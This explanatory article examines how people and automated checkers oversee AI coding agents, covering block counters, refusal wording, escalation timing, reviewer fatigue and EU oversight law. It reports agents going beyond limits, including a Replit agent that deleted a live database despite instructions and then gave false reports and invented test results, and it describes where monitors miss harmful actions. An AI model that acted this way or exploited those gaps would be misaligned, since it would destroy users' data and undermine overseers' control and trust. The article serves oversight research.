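Suppose an agent proposes only acceptable actions, and the checker makes mistakes. Let f be the chance that it blocks an action after allowing the previous one, and b the chance that it blocks an action after blocking the previous one. The average number of actions before three blocks in a row is

(1/f + 1 + b)/b²

and the average number before 20 blocks in total is

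1/f + 19(1 + (1 − b)/f)

If each false alarm is independent of the previous one, b equals f and the second formula simplifies to 20/f. The table shows each counter on its own.

| Block after an allowed action, f (%) | Block after a block, b (%) | Actions until 3 in a row | Actions until 20 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 15.7 million | 5,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 8,420 | 400 |
| 30 | 30 | 51 | 67 |
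| 0.4 | 50 | 1,006 | 2,644 |
| 5 | 50 | 86 | 229 |
| 5 | 80 | 34 | 115 |

Anthropic measured the 0.4 percent rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The checker first runs a fast filter, which wrongly blocks 8.5 percent of acceptable actions, and then more carefully reviews whatever the filter flagged. At 0.4 percent, unrelated false alarms would almost never produce three blocks in a row, so three in a row are probably connected.

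A total of 20 blocks is harder to interpret, because a long session can reach it through false alarms alone. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 5 percent, the rule brings in a person after about 400 harmless actions. The limit is still needed for an agent that does something harmless after each blocked attempt, since that agent never reaches three blocks in a row. If the checker blocks every second action, the 20th block comes at the 39th action.

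The share of sessions with a block is a poor measure of the agent's behaviour. At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the checker is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10 percent chance of containing a false alarm. Anthropic would need to separate correct blocks from mistaken ones to support its claim.

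Neither counter includes the harmful actions that the checker lets through. In Anthropic's test, the checker missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overreach. If an agent repeatedly attempts the same forbidden result and the checker has an independent 17 percent chance of missing each attempt, it blocks the first three with a probability of 0.83³, or 57 percent. In the other 43 percent of cases, an attempt succeeds before the counter alerts a human. The real share is probably below 43 percent, because a checker that catches one attempt will often catch the next. But if an action does its damage the first time it succeeds, waiting for three blocks before alerting a human may be too late.

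### Why retries are not independent

A checker usually repeats a mistake because it still lacks the same fact. If nobody has told it that a company's package server is trustworthy, it may block every attempt to use that server. Anthropic says repeated blocks on one destination usually have this cause, and recommends adding the destination to a list of trusted ones. The user can also write a standing permission for a command that should always run without review or, for a single exception, state the intention in the next message.

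The problem is worse because the checker reads the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but normally neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, and the output so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence it. In the migration example, the agent might look up the database address and confirm that it leads to the test copy. The checker wouldn't see that result, so the second attempt would look much like the first. The agent's best option is to appeal to the user, whose messages the checker does read.

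The agent's response to one block also affects the chance of another. Switching to a safer route lowers that chance, and retrying the same command with a small change raises it. Three blocks in a row can therefore mean that the checker lacks context, that the task can't be done without the forbidden action, or that the agent keeps trying despite the blocks. The person who answers the call should read all three commands to tell which. Three attempts to use the same company server suggest a gap in the settings, but if the agent tried three different ways to empty the live database, the person should stop it.

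### What a refusal should tell the agent

An agent with fixed weights can respond to a refusal only through what the refusal adds to its context. In September 2026, the reason Claude Code passed on was usually the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". By November, it usually named the rule the action had broken, such as the one on data exfiltration (sending private data outside). Cursor's checker sends back an explanation. According to the company, the agent can use it to continue more safely in most blocked cases, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats in this mode. Cursor does not compare these results with refusals that lack an explanation, so it is unknown how much the explanation helps.

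For the migration, a good refusal would be: "This address leads to the live customer database. Do not delete or empty its tables by any command. Use the test copy at the address below, or ask the user." It forbids the result, however the command is worded, and gives the agent other ways to proceed. A refusal should describe the harm rather than the exact feature that triggered the checker, because an agent intent on finishing could avoid that feature and still cause the harm.

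The refusal also has to last. If a user tells Claude not to push code, the checker blocks matching actions until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes the conditions for lifting it have been met. However, Anthropic warns that the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A user who needs a guarantee has to put the rule in the settings.

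Approvals are deliberately read more narrowly than refusals. "You can force-push" is not enough, because the user has to name the branch whose history the command would overwrite, and the approval normally covers only one action. This makes sense because reading an approval too broadly can destroy data, while reading a refusal too broadly usually just leads to an extra question. Some blocks hold even if the user approves the action in the conversation. To send private data externally, for instance, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

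A supervisor can also change what the agent is able to do. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes six responses besides allowing and refusing: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. In the migration, narrowing could leave the agent with read-only access to the live database, and modifying could replace the live address with the test one, whether or not the agent heeds an explanation.

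Tallam also wants decisions to depend on what has already happened in the session. An agent that has read confidential files could lose the right to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session, even if sending would otherwise be allowed. A block counter can't detect that combination if the checker allows both steps. Tallam tested the software that makes these decisions, but not the whole system with working agents.

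### When the agent presses on

An explanation helps only if ignorance was the reason for the action. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it may misunderstand what a command affects, it may knowingly exceed what the user allowed in order to finish the task, hostile instructions in a file may have redirected it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Giving the agent the right database address corrects a misunderstanding, and it may restrain an overeager agent that respects the user's limits. In the last two cases, the agent can know exactly which database it is about to empty and still have the same reason to empty it.

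Anthropic describes three cases from its own sessions in which Claude was blocked and then either found a safer route or asked the user. In one, the agent had asked for full administrative control when its task needed only permission to read billing data. In another, it had tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. The company chose these cases to illustrate success, so we can't infer from them how often agents cooperate.

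In the third case, an agent with no hostile aim failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The obstacle was technical, but an agent that treats a refusal as one more obstacle could also look for another route to the same goal, and that route may be more harmful than the first.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had earlier invented data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Because instructions had already failed, more of them would have been unlikely to help.

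When an agent repeats an attempt after a clear explanation, missing knowledge is less likely to be the cause, so a more detailed hint is the wrong next step. The supervisor should first cut the agent's access to whatever is at risk and then call a person, because the call alone doesn't protect the database while that person is on the way. With the 17 percent miss rate from before, calling someone after the second block leaves a 31 percent chance that one of the two attempts has already succeeded.

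Calling a person after every block would be excessive for most actions. Anthropic argues that false alarms are bearable in long sessions because each one now requires only one retry from the agent. With a limit of one block, the user would be called unnecessarily about once every 250 acceptable actions. A team can reserve that limit for a few outcomes, such as the loss of live data, and keep the higher limits for the rest.

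### What late escalation costs

A field experiment at Alibaba suggests that the timing of escalation affects how well people can repair the work. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers on the company's shopping platform, Taobao, in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that answered standard enquiries while they handled other enquiries themselves. The remaining 345 handled all enquiries without the agent.

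An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and passed a chat to the supervising worker if the problem exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also take over earlier on their own judgement. In either case, the worker then finished the chat. Wang and colleagues compared 11,069 chats that began with the agent to similar chats that a person handled throughout. They counted a problem as unresolved if the customer came back about it within seven days.

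| What happened in the chat | Share of chats (%) | Change in duration (%) | Change in customers returning (percentage points) | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated a technical problem | 44.1 | +19.1 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker took over first | 12.3 | +9.5 | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Algorithm escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6 | +40.8 | +6 | −0.93 |
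| No escalation | 35.0 | −64.6 | No clear change | −0.86 |

Technical escalations took extra time but preserved quality. Escalations after customer frustration had the worst results on every measure. They tended to come later in the chat, when the customer's mood had soured. Workers who acted on their own judgement stepped in much earlier.

Workers also behaved differently after taking over a chat with a frustrated customer. They replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, and did less to find out what was wrong or offer solutions than in other takeovers, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers put in less effort because they saw little chance of rescuing the chat. Workers put in similar effort after technical escalations and after takeovers they had started themselves, which suggests that timing matters more than who makes the decision.

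The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the company randomised access to the agent, not the moment of escalation. The matching accounted for factors such as the type of enquiry and the customer's history, but it couldn't account for frustration that developed during the chat. Some of these customers would have been difficult for a person to help as well. The ratings are especially weak evidence about delay. They fell by 0.86 even in chats that nobody escalated, although those customers were no more likely to return, so much of the drop may reflect dislike of how the agent communicated. The longer chats and the extra returning customers are better evidence, though they have the same matching problem.

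Across all standard enquiries, including those that workers in the agent group handled, the agent shortened chats by 16.8 percent and lowered ratings by 0.41 points. Ratings for the other enquiries, which people still answered, rose by 0.09, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Nearly two-thirds of the agent's chats needed a person, but the system was built in May 2024, so that share is a poor guide to current agents. How workers react to a conversation that is already going badly may have changed less since then.

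Even when nobody is frustrated, a late takeover from a coding agent can leave a person with twenty half-finished changes to understand, so it matters which signal triggers escalation. Frustration and a long run of blocks both appear after things have gone wrong, but a request beyond the agent's abilities can be apparent before the agent has done any damage.

### When to take control and give it back

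Yan and colleagues treat taking over from the agent and handing control back as parts of one problem. In their model, a project switches between periods when the agent works alone and periods when a person directs the work with the agent's help and chooses how thoroughly to check it. They count two kinds of incident, one where the agent holds or reports a false belief about the project and one where it proposes or takes an action that cannot work or isn't allowed.

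The central assumption is that one incident makes others more likely for a while. An agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then spoils its next diagnosis. With only one kind of incident, and an effect that halves at regular intervals, the expected rate of incidents at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α · 2^(−(t − tᵢ)/h)

Here μ is the baseline rate, tᵢ is the time of the i-th past incident, α is how much each incident adds to the rate, and h is the half-life of that addition. This is a Hawkes process, which seismologists use to model aftershocks.

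Suppose the baseline rate μ is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises the rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. Each incident takes 60 minutes to repair. A person in control prevents all incidents but spends an extra 24 minutes per hour doing so, so control saves time only while the rate exceeds 24/60, or 0.4 incidents an hour. The table assumes that no further incident occurs.

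| Incidents just now | Rate at once | Time until the rate falls to 0.4 | Net saving from human control in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Already below | None |
| One | 0.5 | 12 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| Two | 0.9 | 42 minutes | 8.9 minutes |

Each change of control also takes time, because someone has to read up on the work. If the takeover and the return together take 5 minutes, at least two incidents are needed to justify them. The actual time saved would be somewhat greater, because preventing an incident also prevents those it would have set off.

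The full model weighs the quality of the project against the costs of running it, checking it, handing it over, and letting its results fluctuate. A learned policy, rather than a set of fixed thresholds, determines how urgently to switch, and the switch then happens at a random moment. At an urgency of 2 per hour, the average wait is half an hour, and the chance of a switch within ten minutes is only 28 percent. Yan and colleagues state that the mechanism is not an emergency stop and that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

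There is some evidence that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted the model to records of coding agents and tested it on 78 further sessions with 52 incidents. It predicted their timing better than a model that ignored earlier incidents, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90 percent interval 3.0 to 17.6). Spread evenly over the incidents, this gain makes each one about 21 percent more likely under the model that accounts for earlier incidents. In a second set of 950 agent runs, earlier failures also helped to predict later ones. The researchers call these tests exploratory, and their incident labels are provisional.

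Incidents can cluster because one causes the next or because a hard task produces several for the same reason. The cause hardly matters when deciding whether to take over, since recent trouble predicts more trouble either way, but it matters much more when deciding when to hand control back. If confusion caused the cluster, an hour of careful human work may clear it up, but if the task is too hard for the agent, the risk will be just as high when the agent resumes.

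The evidence on control comes entirely from simulation. When the simulated project started under the agent's control, the learned policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in charge throughout. When it started under human control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the human in charge throughout. A version without the fading memory of incidents scored −97.2 when the human started in control, so switching control without that memory was worse than never handing it to the agent.

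The share of time under human control depended heavily on the assumptions. For projects that began with the agent, it was 0.9 percent when incidents had half the standard effect on one another, 46 percent at the standard strength, and 74 percent at one and a half times that. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value reduced the share from 76 to 14 percent. A higher fee for each handover made both the person and the agent keep control longer. A company would have to measure these quantities before using a schedule from the model. It would also need to notice incidents promptly, since the simulation assumes the supervisor sees each one as it happens.

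A fading memory is useful even without the numbers. Claude Code's first counter resets after one allowed action, while its second keeps its total until it reaches 20. A counter in between could add 1 for each block and halve the total every 20 actions. An agent blocked on every second action would pass a limit of 3 at its fourth block, on the seventh action, while blocks 100 actions apart would never bring the total much above 1. Yan and colleagues did not test this extension of the model's idea, and the limit would have to suit the checker's false-alarm rate.

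### What to settle before the agent resumes

Claude Code returns control to the agent after one approval. That is reasonable when the blocks were false alarms, since the user's approval is good evidence that the action was acceptable. But the approval doesn't give the checker the context it lacked, so the same blocks may recur unless the user also corrects the settings. Users can also approve actions by mistake. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, participants let most dangerous commands through.

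If the agent was at fault, one good action proves little about the next, and neither does an hour without problems under human control, because the person was making the choices. A better test is to let the agent propose actions while a person approves each one. Even then, an agent that makes a bad proposal 26 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of making ten good ones in a row. To rule out a rate of 5 percent with the same confidence, the person would need to see about 59 good proposals in a row. Few supervisors will review that many, which is a reason to return access in stages, starting with work that they can undo.

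The agent also needs an accurate account of what changed while the person was in control. Its earlier mistakes are still in its context and can affect later work. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which wrong earlier steps in the context lowered a model's accuracy on later ones, although the tested models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The supervisor can avoid the problem by starting a new session with a short summary of the work. But a new session drops every refusal the agent received in the old one, so the supervisor should first turn any that still apply into standing rules.

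## How much supervision a person can give well

The threshold formula represents the person by a single number, the probability of answering correctly. In practice, that probability depends on how many requests the person has already answered, what each request shows, and how the last few turned out. Asking more often can therefore make each answer less reliable, and past some point it leads to more harm.

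### Approving each action or monitoring

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. The levels in between matter most for AI agents. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) summarises these as suggesting an action, acting unless a person vetoes it, and acting first and then informing the person.

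Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added in 2000 that one system can work at different levels of automation in different parts of a job. They divided the job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A coding agent might be highly automated in the first three stages, free to read any file and choose its own migration plan, but much less automated in the fourth, where it needs approval to run a command.

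A supervisor can approve each action before the agent takes it, or monitor the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. Approval should be safer when attention lapses, because an unanswered request stops the action, though a bored reviewer may well click "yes" rather than leave the agent waiting. Monitoring requires fewer decisions, but it can't prevent damage that is complete before anyone reacts, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

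Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more, as they move from approving actions to monitoring them. The study also used Claude to classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The common reasons listed do not include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that. The interruptions are evidence that these users are watching, but they do not show how much harm the users prevent.

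Part of the shift may have nothing to do with skill. At the time, Claude Code made users approve each action unless they changed the settings, so some users were just turning off a default they disliked. People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

People also supervise complicated work less closely than simple work. When Claude worked in other companies' software, people had some involvement in 87 percent of its actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, the agent partly makes up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though not necessarily at the right moments.

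The company concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It sells a product that such rules would slow down, so its conclusion needs support from independent sources.

Interviews with three Anthropic customers suggest that experienced users choose how to supervise an agent according to the action it is taking. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes running three or four sessions at once in auto mode, but reading every review of a colleague's code before the agent sends it. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts on its own site, so they are better evidence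 of how people supervise agents than of how well that supervision works.

Independent research describes supervision as less orderly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities, so the same risky job may get close review from one person and hardly any from a colleague. Only 20 percent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes supervision as a changing set of ad hoc practices that begins when developers configure the agent and plan the work. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that following an agent too closely turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

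### Why attentive people miss things

People get worse at noticing rare events during a long watch, an effect called vigilance decline. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Programmers who review an agent's work also look for rare errors, and their attention may fade much sooner.

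Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent whose results the researchers had arranged in advance. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. On the remaining two it contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the checks.

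Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often before seeing a visible failure as afterwards, so any boost to their attention was brief.

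Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what an automated system reports instead of looking for evidence against it. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of the 71 silent defects with a result. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, which shows that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked. No group worked without an agent, so the study can't separate automation bias from the ordinary difficulty of finding bugs.

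The time participants spent was a better guide to whether they caught a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others, although finding and fixing a defect itself takes time. Programming skill also helped, with beginners catching 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, but those groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than occasional ones, so practice at delegating does not make up for a lack of programming skill.

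Alarm fatigue is when people get so many harmless alarms that they start to ignore them or switch them off. Permission prompts can have the same effect. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts and start a quarter of their interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe, and someone working on a disposable copy may have good reason to turn the prompts off. But a tool that asks permission for everything can end up with less supervision than one that asks rarely, because its users turn the prompts off.

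### A dangerous command among the prompts

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts. An outside research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and gave them coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

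The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 |

Having a person review whatever the checker lets through may add little protection. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed. If people and checker made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16, so both seem to tend to miss the same commands. A person who saw only a handful of doubtful cases might do better than these testers, who also had to answer all the routine prompts.

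The testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's catch rate stayed the same. Alarm fatigue would explain this fall, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who had got through 50 prompts by the time the command appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

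There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers had no customer records or unfinished work of their own to lose, and people may look harder at a command that could destroy their own project. The article also doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the harmful ones. More careful reviewers could do several times better than the testers' 13.6 percent and still fall short of the checker's 89 percent, but the size of the gap on real projects is unknown.

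Records of real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so they may have picked manual approval for work where an agent could do the most damage, as the engineer at Gusto does.

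### When more questions let more harm through

The earlier formula for a fallible person assumed a single probability of a right answer. With permission prompts, nearly all the mistakes are approvals of actions that the person should have refused. Let k be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and assume that the reviewer never refuses a right one. As before, p is the probability that the agent's action is right, c the cost of asking and L the cost of an error. Asking now costs c + (1 − p)(1 − k)L, because some wrong actions get through anyway, and it is cheaper than acting when

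p < 1 − c/(kL)

For the configuration file, where a question takes 2 minutes and an error wastes 50, the threshold below which the agent should ask was 96 percent confidence with a perfect reviewer. With a reviewer who catches 17 percent of wrong actions, like the testers early in a session, the threshold falls to 76 percent. With one who catches 5 percent, it falls to 20 percent, so the question is worth asking only when the action is at least four times as likely to be wrong as right. Acting at 30 percent confidence is still unsafe, but this reviewer adds almost nothing, so the team needs another safeguard, such as an automated block or a tested backup.

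The formula treats k as fixed, but k may change with the number of questions. As an invented example, suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, 10 of which would do harm, and the threshold determines how many of the most doubtful actions go to a reviewer.

| Requests per day | Harmful actions among them | Share of those the reviewer catches (%) | Harmful actions that get through | Harmful actions that get through if the reviewer always catches 80% |
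|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 80 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 8 | 75 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 9 | 50 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

If the reviewer never tires, each stricter threshold prevents more harm. But when the reviewer does tire, going from 20 requests to 50 lets more harmful actions through, because the reviewer sees one more harmful action but misses more of the eight that were already among the 20. Asking this reviewer about every action lets nine of the ten harmful ones through.

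Between 20 and 50 requests, each extra request therefore lowers the catch rate by about 0.8 percentage points. If eight harmful actions are already in the queue and each one missed wastes 50 minutes, the lower catch rate adds an expected loss of about 3.3 minutes to the 2 minutes the reviewer spends on the request itself. This raises c from 2 minutes to 5.3. For a reviewer who catches 75 percent, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.86.

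The turning point depends on how fast the catch rate falls, which a team would have to measure for its own reviewers. The team could add dangerous-looking test commands to the queue at different times of day, with the software set never to run them, and count how many the reviewers refuse. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed may also help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three. They caught 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

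### Reviewing the plan instead of each command

A team can also reduce the number of requests by asking users to approve something larger than a single command. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, so one request covers dozens of commands. The user can then catch a mistaken idea before the agent builds on it, and can judge the plan by what they wanted, which is what they know best. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests.

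People who send back two plans in five are at least reading them, but the difference does not measure how well they detect errors. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while most single commands give them no reason to object. No tester in the August study had to find a dangerous step in a plan.

Other research supports asking early. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier finding that users preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the finished result, because an early error can spread through later work and force a restart. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting it.

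A person reviewing a plan can't catch an error that arises only when the agent carries it out. In the migration example, the plan might be to rebuild the tables in the test environment and rerun the tests. The user would be right to approve it, but the address in the agent's configuration would still lead to the live database. Every command therefore has to be checked against the plan, and an automated checker is better suited to this than a person who has already read fifty commands. The person can then review the plan and the few commands that could do irreversible damage. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes a similar division, in which low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. It also recommends checkpoints, so that developers can undo an action instead of having to catch every problem in advance.

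### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

Many governments require a person to oversee decisions made with algorithms, such as those about welfare payments or bail. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 of these policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He argues that the policies fail to protect people and can do harm.

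Green starts with evidence that people can't provide the oversight of algorithms that policies expect of them. In one of his examples, police officers in London put too much trust in matches from a face recognition system. A policy that relies on such oversight gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and defend it by saying that a person makes the final decision. When that decision is wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can both blame the overseer, who may have had little chance of catching the error. Overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green told the Financial Times in remarks quoted in Hindi's *Green* (2025).

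If the commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers had been real, the logs would record that a person had approved 910 of them. A company could present that record as proof of human control, even though most of the approvals had not protected anything.

Green wants to make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve that justification.

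One response to poor oversight is to improve it, with more time per case, better training and clearer information. The rise from 28 to 51 percent in the Python study suggests that this is possible. But reviewers who had just seen what they missed still let about half of the next defects through, and Green's demand for evidence also applies to the improved oversight.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), another reply, accepts his evidence and holds that regulators should examine whether oversight is effective, though it notes that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to this. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but needs an experiment with realistic cases and a realistic workload to find out whether the overseer would press it in time.

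Catching errors is only part of a supervisor's job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people bring context, preferences and expertise that the agent lacks, and can adapt when requirements change. For example, a programmer who misses most dangerous commands may still know that the company plans to retire the database next week. The paper also cites several systems in which a person and an agent together did better than the agent alone.

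Green's argument is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present, and weaker against rules that require a company to show how many errors its overseers catch. Automated checkers should meet the same standard, since they can also make an unsafe agent look safe. Anthropic's checker missed some real cases of overreach in the company's earlier test, and most of the published evidence for the checker comes from Anthropic.

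### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI in certain products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. The requirement usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary coding agent, but it might apply to one that a company builds into a high-risk system.

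The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
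- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

None of this requires a person to approve each action, so monitoring with the power to intervene can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum. A second reviewer adds more when the two make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6 percent of errors would together catch 25 percent, and fewer if they tended to miss the same errors.

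The duty concerning automation bias only requires the provider to make awareness possible, and a warning in a manual might do that without making anyone more careful. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise how unevenly the law divides responsibility between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A provider can explain the bias and build a clear display, but the deployer decides whether an overseer gets 20 cases a day or 200. If overseers catch a smaller share of problems as their workload grows, that decision may matter more than anything in the design.

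These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
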